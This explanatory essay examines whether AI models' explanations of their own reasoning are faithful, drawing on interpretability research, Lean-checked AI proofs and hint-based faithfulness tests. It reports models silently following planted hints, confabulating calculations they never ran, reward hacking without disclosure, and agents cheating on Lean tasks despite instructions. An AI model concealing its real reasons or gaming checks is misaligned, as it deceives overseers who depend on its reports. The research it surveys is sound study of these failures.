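# Can an AI Model's Explanation of Its Own Method Be Trusted?

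## What is a model's explanation of its method, and what would make it true?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. When someone asks an assistant how it reached an answer, it usually gives a fluent and sensible account. Such an account is called a self-explanation, meaning a model's statement, in ordinary language, of how or why it produced an answer. But a program that is good at continuing text can write a sensible account of a method whether or not it used that method. To tell whether it did, we need some idea of what happens inside the program and some agreement about what we mean by "how".

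### From one token to the next

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the end of the text, and the model repeats the computation for the next token. Developers train the model on a huge body of text, adjusting billions of numerical weights until it predicts the next token well. The model's internal methods are a result of this training rather than rules written by hand.

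Most current models share one design, the decoder-only transformer, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, lay out step by step. A table turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their result to the vectors and do not overwrite them. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling:

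m = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = m + FeedForward(m)

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, so a model with this design can take more steps only by writing more tokens and reading them back. This is a large part of why models do better on hard problems when they reason in writing first.

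A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the activations change with every input, so finding out how the model handled a particular question requires looking at its activations. These are hard to interpret neuron by neuron because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that stand for something recognisable, such as "number ending in 6". A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sets two conditions for calling a pattern a feature of a concept. The strength of the pattern has to predict whether the concept is present, and changing the pattern has to change what the model does about that concept.

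The second condition calls for an intervention, in which a researcher deliberately changes a model's input, written reasoning or activations to see what depends on them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example from an older Claude model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". The researchers replaced these with the features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This showed that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step, which the answer "Austin" would not have been enough to show. A model's mechanism is the full set of such internal steps that turn an input into an output.

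### Three texts that look alike

A model can produce at least three kinds of text that a reader might take for a record of its method, and it produces each in a different way.

The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. An explanation on request comes after the answer, when a user asks why. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes the two by what each text depends on. Suppose x is the question, r the chain of thought, y the answer and z the later explanation. With a chain of thought, the model draws r from p(r | x), the probability of r given x, and then y from p(y | x, r). With an explanation afterwards, it draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). The answer can therefore depend on r but not on z, which is written after it.

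A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain of thought can shape the answer, but it may not. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, could often predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the chain of thought began. The chain of thought can therefore be a justification for an answer that was already settled.

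*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example of an explanation on request. The model answers a multiple-choice question. A new prompt then repeats the question and the answer and ends with "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and the model continues from there. This continuation is a new computation with the answer in its input. It could draw on whatever drove the choice, since attention can read the activations at earlier positions in the text. It could also infer a good reason for (X) from the question and the answer, as any outsider could. The architecture does not determine which of these happens. A report of the model's earlier state counts as introspection if that state caused the report, but not if the model worked backwards from the answer.

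Another kind of explanation is the polished write-up, such as a proof, a lab report, or the text a model puts under the heading "Solution". It is meant to get a reader from the premises to the conclusion, so it leaves out dead ends and puts the steps in an order that may have little to do with the order of discovery. Human mathematicians write this way too, and nobody accuses them of lying, because a proof does not claim to record how it was found. The write-up becomes misleading when a reader takes it for such a record. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, a 2025 study of reasoning models, checks for this gap by giving a second model the chain of thought and the final explanation and asking whether they agree. The second model's instructions describe the typical mismatch, in which the first model guesses during its reasoning and then presents the guess as the result of a careful derivation.

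Researchers often treat one of these texts as another. In the position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,000 recent papers centred on chain of thought. By their count, about 21.7 per cent rely on it to interpret the model, with systems or safety arguments that would fail if the text did not match the model's actual reasoning.

### Plausible and faithful

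The standard terms for judging an explanation are plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated these two qualities, which researchers had repeatedly conflated, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

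A model can give a reason for its choice that is accurate but didn't determine the choice. Suppose a teacher pastes two student essays into a chat and asks which is better. The model picks the first and explains that its thesis is clearer. The teacher rereads both essays and agrees that the first thesis is clearer. The teacher then pastes the same essays into a new chat in the opposite order. The model again picks the essay that comes first, this time praising its range of sources. Over thirty pairs of essays, each tried in both orders, the model picks the first essay nearly every time.

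The explanation was plausible, and its description of the essays was true. But it was a false account of how the model chose, because the choice depended on position and the clear thesis had almost no effect. A counterfactual, which is a slightly altered version of the input used to see whether the answer changes, revealed this. The teacher's careful rereading didn't help because it only tested the essays.

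Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations make users more successful doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each of its outputs, but instead highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, yet every highlight is false about what the model did. The example is contrived, but it shows that an explanation can help users without being accurate. They worry more about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing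 but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

A model can also be wrong and still explain faithfully how it went wrong, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. If the model had written "I chose this essay because it came first", it would have given the teacher a faithful explanation of a worthless verdict.

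All of this depends on the model's "reasoning process", which no one can observe directly and compare with the explanation. Every test of faithfulness therefore uses some stand-in, as Sun stresses. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The survey by Barez and colleagues contradicts this assumption, because two models can behave identically while one relies on something general and the other on a brittle shortcut. Most shortcuts can be exposed by some input, as the one in the essay example was, but the teacher had to think of swapping the order. Tests of a model's behavior are much better at refuting an explanation than at confirming one, because a confirmation would have to cover inputs that no one has tried.

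Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation that leaves out information, so a determined critic can always find an input where it doesn't match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose assessing how faithful an explanation is on particular tasks and inputs.

### What "how" can mean

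Suppose the teacher had asked the model, "How did you choose?" One kind of answer gives reasons, which are the qualities of the essays that counted in the decision. Another describes a procedure, such as reading both essays, comparing their theses, comparing their evidence, and picking a winner. A third would describe the mechanism by naming the features in particular layers that raised the probability of the word "first". These answers describe the choice at different levels, and a model can be right at one level and wrong at another.

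One example is a network trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. People would probably add the numbers in the usual way, with carries, and then subtract twelve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned to do it with a method based on the Fourier transform, which rewrites quantities as combinations of waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. If the network could talk, it would be right to say that it had computed the remainder of the sum, but wrong to say that it had done so by adding digits and carrying.

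*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr had earlier used to study the mind. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes how the hardware or network carries them out. Marr's example was a cash register. The rules of arithmetic explain why the total does not depend on the order of the items, and a person can know this without opening the machine. Procedure and mechanism correspond roughly to Marr's lower two levels. Reasons fit less well, because they concern what counted in one particular decision, while the computational level describes a whole type of problem.

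Ku and colleagues also report a result on GPT-4, a 2023 model, that shows why the levels need separating. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in ordinary text. "I counted the letters" would describe the task well enough but would describe the procedure poorly, since counting letters one at a time is about as easy for 29 as for 30.

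*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends models against the charge that they cannot explain themselves. It argues that people asked for their reasons do not describe their neural activity, which they have no access to, but give an account in terms of content, and that a model that does the same is explaining itself in the normal way. The point about mechanism seems right, and it may not even be possible to put every internal computation into ordinary words, a worry that Barez and colleagues take seriously in their survey. But the standard proposed for an explanation in terms of content is that it give reasons which, if true, make the answer make sense. The explanation in the essay case easily meets this standard even though it is false, because a clear thesis is a reason to prefer an essay but was not why the model preferred it.

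A "reason" can mean a consideration that supports the answer or one that helped to produce it. For deciding which essay deserves the prize, support is enough, and the teacher can weigh "clearer thesis" as an argument without knowing where it came from. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations in much this way when they assist a human decision. To be faithful, though, an explanation must give reasons that helped to produce the answer. If the clear thesis helped to produce the verdict, making it less clear should at least sometimes change that verdict.

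Comparisons with people often shift between these levels. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, contrasts language models with humans who think out loud, whose words can mostly be taken to match their thoughts. This can be consistent with the claim that humans have no access to their own mechanism, because a person may be able to report the steps of a long division fairly accurately without knowing what their neurons did.

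### Ways of getting it wrong

False accounts go wrong in different ways, and a test that catches one kind of error may miss another.

**Omission** means leaving out something that affected the answer, as the model did with the order of the essays. Eftekharizadeh tested for this by adding to each question a sentence in which a "domain expert" endorses a wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when explaining their answers, three of the four models examined credited the expert in 1.8 per cent of cases or fewer. Eftekharizadeh notes that the computation that wrote the explanation may not have used the cue at all, or may have used it without naming it.

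Every explanation leaves out a great deal, and people disagree about whether an omission makes one unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can fail to mention a hint and still be faithful, and examines how much of the hint's effect on the answer passes through the written reasoning. This view has some merit, because a chain of thought might carry out the steps that the hint prompted without saying where the idea came from. That omission may be fine for a reader who wants to follow the reasoning, but it leaves out what a reader needs to know to judge whether a fake expert can sway the model.

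**Invention** means describing something that did not happen. When Anthropic asked a Claude model for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence inside the model that it had. Their tools captured only a fraction of the model's computation, so this suggests the calculation did not happen but does not prove it. An invented account of a model's own reasons or states is usually called confabulation if it sounds sincere.

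The remaining error is to describe **a correct method that was not the one used**, as when Claude described carrying the one in a sum it had done another way. This error is hard to detect because the described method gives the right answer. Suppose the model in the essay case had claimed to score both essays on a five-point rubric. If the rubric was good and the teacher applied it by hand and got the same winner, the teacher would have good reason to trust the verdict. But the match would not be evidence that the model had used the rubric, since choosing by position would have produced the same verdict. To find out which method the model used, the teacher would need a pair of essays for which the two methods pick different winners, or a way to look at the model's activations.

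## If the result can be checked, does it matter how the model reached it?

Once the teacher has confirmed the winning essay by hand, they can award the prize and ignore the model's reasons. Some people who build AI models take this attitude to their models in general. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues for it in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an essay by the journalist John Pavlus. Bubeck wants models that solve important problems, and finds it more productive to discuss what they can do than to explain it away. In the same essay, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows which statistical associations it relies on, but its predictions seem to work.

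Mathematics is the best case for this view, because mathematicians can check a proof completely. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had found it by working with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The code was 17 million lines long. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. But one day after the release, the developers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in this one in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

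On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, several readers had reported problems about eight hours later, which they had found with the help of AI models. The fact that people could read Masullo's proof didn't make it any safer to believe.

### What Lean checks

About a hundred years ago, the mathematician David Hilbert formally defined a proof, as Nesterov (2026) recounts in *Can AI truly prove anything?*. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. For example, if "A" and "A implies B" are already on the list, "B" may come next. Lean's rules are richer than Hilbert's, but the idea is the same.

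To use Lean, someone first writes the theorem as code. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* starts with the theorem that 2 equals 2:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

The statement is the part between the first colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so that people can build a long argument piece by piece. Here `rfl`, short for reflexivity, would complete the proof. For longer proofs, people write commands called tactics, which Lean expands into a full proof with every logical step spelled out. A small core program, the kernel, then checks each step against the rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person, a model or a random generator wrote the code.

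A false theorem could still get through if the kernel had a bug or if someone had added an extra axiom. Andrew Sutherland of MIT tested for both on the day of the release and lists the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof, one of them in less than half an hour. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that an error would now have to get past all of these programs.

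The code could also have proved something else under a famous name, for instance by changing a definition. To rule this out, the Lean and Mathlib communities put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The precaution is sensible because models sometimes cheat. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Google DeepMind had set 100 agents to work on 71 conjectures in Lean, and that 14 per cent cheated after DeepMind had told them not to.

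That left people to judge whether Mathlib's statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues for overseeing AI this way in general. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short, but its proof takes hundreds of pages, so a person who checks only the statement and leaves the proof to the kernel has far less to do.

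### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Checking a short statement can still be tricky. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1.) The correct version requires the set K to have at least one point, and concludes:

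there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

The second version omits the requirement that K has a point, which makes it false, since a function on an empty set has no maximum. The third swaps the order of two phrases:

for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)

This is true but trivial, because x can be y. All three are well-formed Lean, and the third takes only a line or two to prove. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, but the proof would not establish the original theorem.

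Lean's conventions can also hide a mistake. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) consider a text that defines n as the least natural number with a certain property, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If no number has the property, r does not exist and the remark is meaningless. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code sets r to 1 without warning and Lean accepts the proof.

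Errors like these can spread through a large project. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and who could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for accuracy mainly with other AI models.

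### A valid proof of the right theorem by another route

If the statement is right and the proof comes with a written explanation, does the Lean check support that explanation? The October 2026 study by Bastounis and colleagues is mainly about this question. It consists of worked examples and a theorem about computability, with no sample of proofs and no error rate.

In the first example, the theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The researchers gave ChatGPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. Astra found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who saw only that the Lean proof had passed might conclude that the original argument was right.

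In the second example, the written proof was correct. To show that the trace of A² is never negative for a symmetric matrix A, it first changed to a basis in which A is diagonal. Astra's Lean proof was also correct, but it skipped the change of basis and used the symmetry of A directly.

The other two examples come from OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper alongside a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5. The Lean result is therefore weaker, and it also depends on a different infinite series. The second mismatch is in a bound on a pressure term. The paper states this bound using one quantity, while the Lean version involves another and reaches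 its bound by a substantially different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They object to treating the Lean check as verification of the written proof. They attribute the mismatches between the two to how models translate proofs into Lean. The model uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. If the written proof has an error, the model can finish only by departing from it. Four hand-picked examples cannot show how often such mismatches occur, though two come from one of the best-known proofs of the year.

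Their computability theorem should be interpreted more cautiously. It shows that no program can decide, in every case, whether a definition like that of n above picks out a number, even with an oracle that determines whether any given program will ever stop. A translator that refused exactly when it should would have to decide this. But the theorem covers every possible text, including contrived ones, so it doesn't imply that translations of ordinary papers usually go wrong.

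Lean permits such departures by design. It treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, as Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*. They give the example of Euclid's proof that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other, and derives a contradiction. A Lean proof can instead compare the triangle with its own mirror image and finish almost immediately. Mao and colleagues call a formal proof "faithful" if it follows the written one step by step. Whether a proof is faithful in this sense is a different question from whether an explanation describes what produced an answer.

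Researchers can check the written argument too, with more work. Mao and colleagues built a system that splits a proof into single claims and gives each its own formal step, keeping the original order and using the results that the text cites. Scripts check some of these conditions, but human experts have to judge whether each formal claim means the same as the original sentence. The method exposed at least 52 gaps across 92 propositions from Euclid, including two citation mistakes in the translated text. *LeanSide* (2026) tests another step-by-step checker on 137 written proofs. The checker passed very few faulty proofs, but it marked 11 of the 56 fully correct ones as containing an error and another four as incomplete. *FaithSieve* (2026) treats a Lean result as strong evidence about a written step only if the formal claim concerns that step and has the same meaning.

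Even a perfect match between the written argument and the Lean proof would show only that the argument is valid. It would not show how the model found the proof, which is partly what the dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is about. A model's statement "I proved it by doing this" can therefore be false even when the theorem, the Lean proof and the written argument are all correct.

### What mathematicians want besides correctness

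Few mathematicians would be content with a certificate that a result is correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected Alpöge's proof to stand. Torres reports that he also expected mathematicians to be unsatisfied with 17 million lines of Lean and to need years to distil the ideas. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, imagines an AI settling a question that has bothered him for years. He would be glad to know the answer, but he would consider the work unfinished if the proof were a huge case-by-case check that didn't explain why the answer is true.

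Benjamin Friedman makes a more philosophical complaint in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts. He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. To know a theorem in his sense, he has to study the proof and convince himself. This is a demanding standard, and mathematicians rely every day on theorems whose proofs they have never read, but it explains why a certificate feels like a poor substitute for a proof they can follow.

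However, Idrissi and Friedman want to understand the theorem, and people can build that understanding from the proof. None of these critics is asking for the model's own account of how it found the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of the primes, do not exist. Number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. Within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, mathematicians were posting increasingly simple versions. Ben Green of Oxford got an elegant one through conversations with Astra. Others refined it further, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened it to three pages by looking for more elementary methods.

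Bryce Kerr, who wrote another of the new versions, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the big picture, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. Kerr compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. He treats the explanation as a source of hints, and judges a hint by trying to prove something with it. It doesn't matter to him whether the hint describes how OpenAI's model found the original proof.

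A true history of the search could still be useful. Knowing which approaches failed could save other people time, and the finished proof may not reveal what suggested the key idea. People who want to find more theorems in the same way have a reason to care about the method that people who only want to understand this theorem don't have.

### When a checked answer is not enough

Most answers from AI models can't be checked the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Suppose a model reports pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The doctor has to decide on treatment before the patient's recovery or further tests can show whether the model was right. Forecasts are even harder to check. If a model gives a 70 per cent chance of a recession next year, what happens that year won't show whether 70 per cent was the right probability.

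People usually fall back on a track record. Over many forecasts, events that the model rated at 70 per cent should happen about 70 per cent of the time, and researchers can compare many diagnoses with later test results. Someone might come to trust AlphaFold this way without knowing its method. But a track record supports trust in the next answer only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. For AI proofs, Idrissi similarly worries that a system might perform differently after an update or on a new subject, so he wants independent audits to continue even after the system has earned a good reputation.

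The method matters here because it determines which cases count as similar. Suppose the X-ray model was trained at a hospital where the sickest patients were scanned in bed with a portable machine, and it relies partly on the look of portable scans. Most of its diagnoses there are right, and later tests confirm them. A clinic that uses portable machines for everyone then adopts the model, and it diagnoses pneumonia far too often. Its explanation, "there is a cloudy patch in the lower left lung", may have been true of many of the earlier X-rays. But the doctors needed to know whether the patch or the type of scan had produced the diagnosis, and they could not learn this by checking whether the diagnoses were right.

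Quanta Magazine's essay describes research by Mitchell in which reasoning models did very well on a set of visual puzzles designed to test abstract reasoning, but partly by using surface-level shortcuts. Mitchell wants models to get the right answer for the right reason so that people can also trust them in fields where answers are harder to verify. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

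Success in mathematics may also not carry over to other fields. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suggests in the essay that models have improved steadily in mathematics and coding because answers are easy to check, which gives developers a signal for training. Diagnosis and forecasting provide a slower and noisier signal. If Kambhampati is right, models may be least reliable in the fields where mistakes are hardest to catch.

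Programming falls in between. A test suite checks a program on a finite number of inputs, and a model could pass it with code that handles only those inputs. Reading the program would expose this, and a formal proof that the program is correct on every input would rule it out. In both cases the model's mechanism doesn't matter, because the users will run the program and not the model. But if they let the model itself make decisions on new inputs, they are relying on its mechanism.

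### Three positions

Bubeck and *Asking the Right Question* represent the view that a checked result needs no explanation of how the model reached it. This seems correct for a theorem proved in Lean, provided someone has also checked the theorem's statement. Mitchell's AlphaFold example extends the view to predictions with a good track record, though her worry about wrong reasons limits which predictions it can cover. The view doesn't cover answers that nobody can check in time.

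A second position is that a model's account is imperfect but useful evidence. The 2025 paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which defends chains of thought that leave out a hint, takes this position. Bubeck sometimes goes further. When Pavlus asked how an OpenAI model had solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, Bubeck replied that the company had released the chain of thought, that anyone could look at it, and that the model was reasoning as a human would. OpenAI had actually released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought, so outsiders often have to work from an edited version.

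According to the third position, only evidence from inside a model can show how it works. Barez and colleagues come close to this in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, arguing that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. The experiment that swapped Texas for California inside a Claude model provides the kind of evidence this position requires. Such evidence is much harder to get than a written explanation, and most users have no access to a model's activations.

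The first position is about whether anyone needs to know the method, so it can be combined with either of the others, which are about how to find out. The second and third conflict with each other. Even if a model's explanations are unreliable, they can be useful to someone who knows how often they are wrong, and about what. To learn this, researchers need cases where they already know what influenced the answer and can compare it with the model's explanation.

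## Do models leave out what influenced their answers?

To create such cases, researchers put a hint about the answer into a question. They then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint, as Eftekharizadeh did with the fake "domain expert". Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased the models of that time by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought never mentioned the cause.

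### How the test works

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and no hint, and records its answers. For each question, the researcher then randomly picks one of the three options the model did not choose and asks again, adding that a Stanford professor favours that option.

Say that 300 answers change, 240 of them to the hinted option and 60 to one of the other two. The researcher keeps the 240 and reads their chains of thought, or more often has another model read them. If 84 mention the hint, the raw rate is:

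84 / 240 = 35 per cent

Some of those 240 answers would have changed without the hint, because software picks a model's tokens partly at random and the answer to a hard question can differ from one attempt to the next. The 60 changes to unhinted options give an idea of how often this happens. They are spread over two options, about 30 each, so the hinted option probably gained about 30 answers by chance too. That leaves 210 switches that the hint caused. If all 84 mentions are among them, the corrected rate is:

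84 / (240 − 30) = 40 per cent

Without the correction, the model is faulted for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. But the correction assumes that random changes of answer are equally likely to land on any option, which is doubtful when the hint points to the correct answer. A model that got a question wrong the first time may solve it on the second attempt, and so match the hint. To avoid this problem, the AI evaluation organisation METR used maths problems without multiple-choice options, and kept only those the model had failed in all ten attempts (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025).

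*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) measures silent use of the hint as a share of all questions. In the example, 156 of the 1,000 answers, or 15.6 per cent, followed the hint without mentioning it. If the model picks the hinted option 3 per cent of the time when there is no hint, the excess over that rate is 12.6 percentage points.

In most of these studies, a model's "faithfulness rate" is how often it mentions a hint that it followed. This is a narrow use of "faithfulness", since the test checks the explanation for only one influence.

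### Two reasoning models in 2025

In April 2025 Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The questions came from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Anthropic used six types of hint. Some were fairly innocent, such as an opinion from the user or a professor, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a symbol that marked the right option in a series of examples. Others were made-up metadata that listed the answer, code that seemed to come from the program grading the test, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. Some hints pointed to the right answer and some to a wrong one.

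When the models used a hint, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent. For the hints about unauthorised access, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1, so someone monitoring R1's reasoning for cheating would have missed about four cases in five.

Chains of thought that omitted a hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving out hints to save space. Omissions were also more common on harder questions.

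Anthropic suspected that its questions were too easy for the models to need written reasoning, and that a model trained to rely on that reasoning would mention hints more often. So it trained Claude further on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding correct results. The mention rate at first rose, relative to its starting value, by 63 per cent on MMLU and 41 per cent on GPQA. It then levelled off at 28 per cent and 20 per cent respectively, despite much more training.

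In the last experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. This imitates reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flaw in how its developers score it. The model came to use the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test settings it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Anthropic's example is a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint that points wrongly to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint, so the reader gets a false reason for the choice.

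Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived and that it tested only two companies' models. It also noted that a model could use these hints without any written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to keep its real reasoning out of the text.

### Newer models

Young's study, published in March 2026, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. The models changed their answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. This figure is not corrected for chance. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate.

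These figures are much higher than Anthropic's, but comparing old models in one study with new ones in another gives only weak evidence of progress, because the rate depends on the test as well as the model. Young also tested R1, which scored 74.8 per cent where Anthropic had found 39. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed.

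Young's data show how much the results depend on the judging method. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A second method searched for phrases that pointed to the hint, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Type of hint | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
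|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata listing the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor hint. A chain of thought may repeat the professor's opinion and then argue for the same option on other grounds. This passes the phrase search, but the main judge may classify it as not relying on the hint. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young concludes that these rates are not an objective property of a model.

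Testing models only with wrong hints may also overstate how often they acknowledge hints. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints on logic puzzles 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent.

People who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final texts. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the models may simply have been following the prompt, which told them to select exactly one answer and did not ask them to justify it.

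Commercial models show the same wide variation. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude followed wrong hints on medical questions 80 per cent of the time, ChatGPT 74 per cent and Gemini 85 per cent. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two almost never did. Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could usually answer correctly without help. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. The rate at which they followed hints without mentioning them exceeded chance by amounts ranging from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 points for GPT-5.5. Some hints that commercial models seem to leave out may have been in the raw reasoning and dropped from the edited version that outsiders see.

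### Asking the model directly

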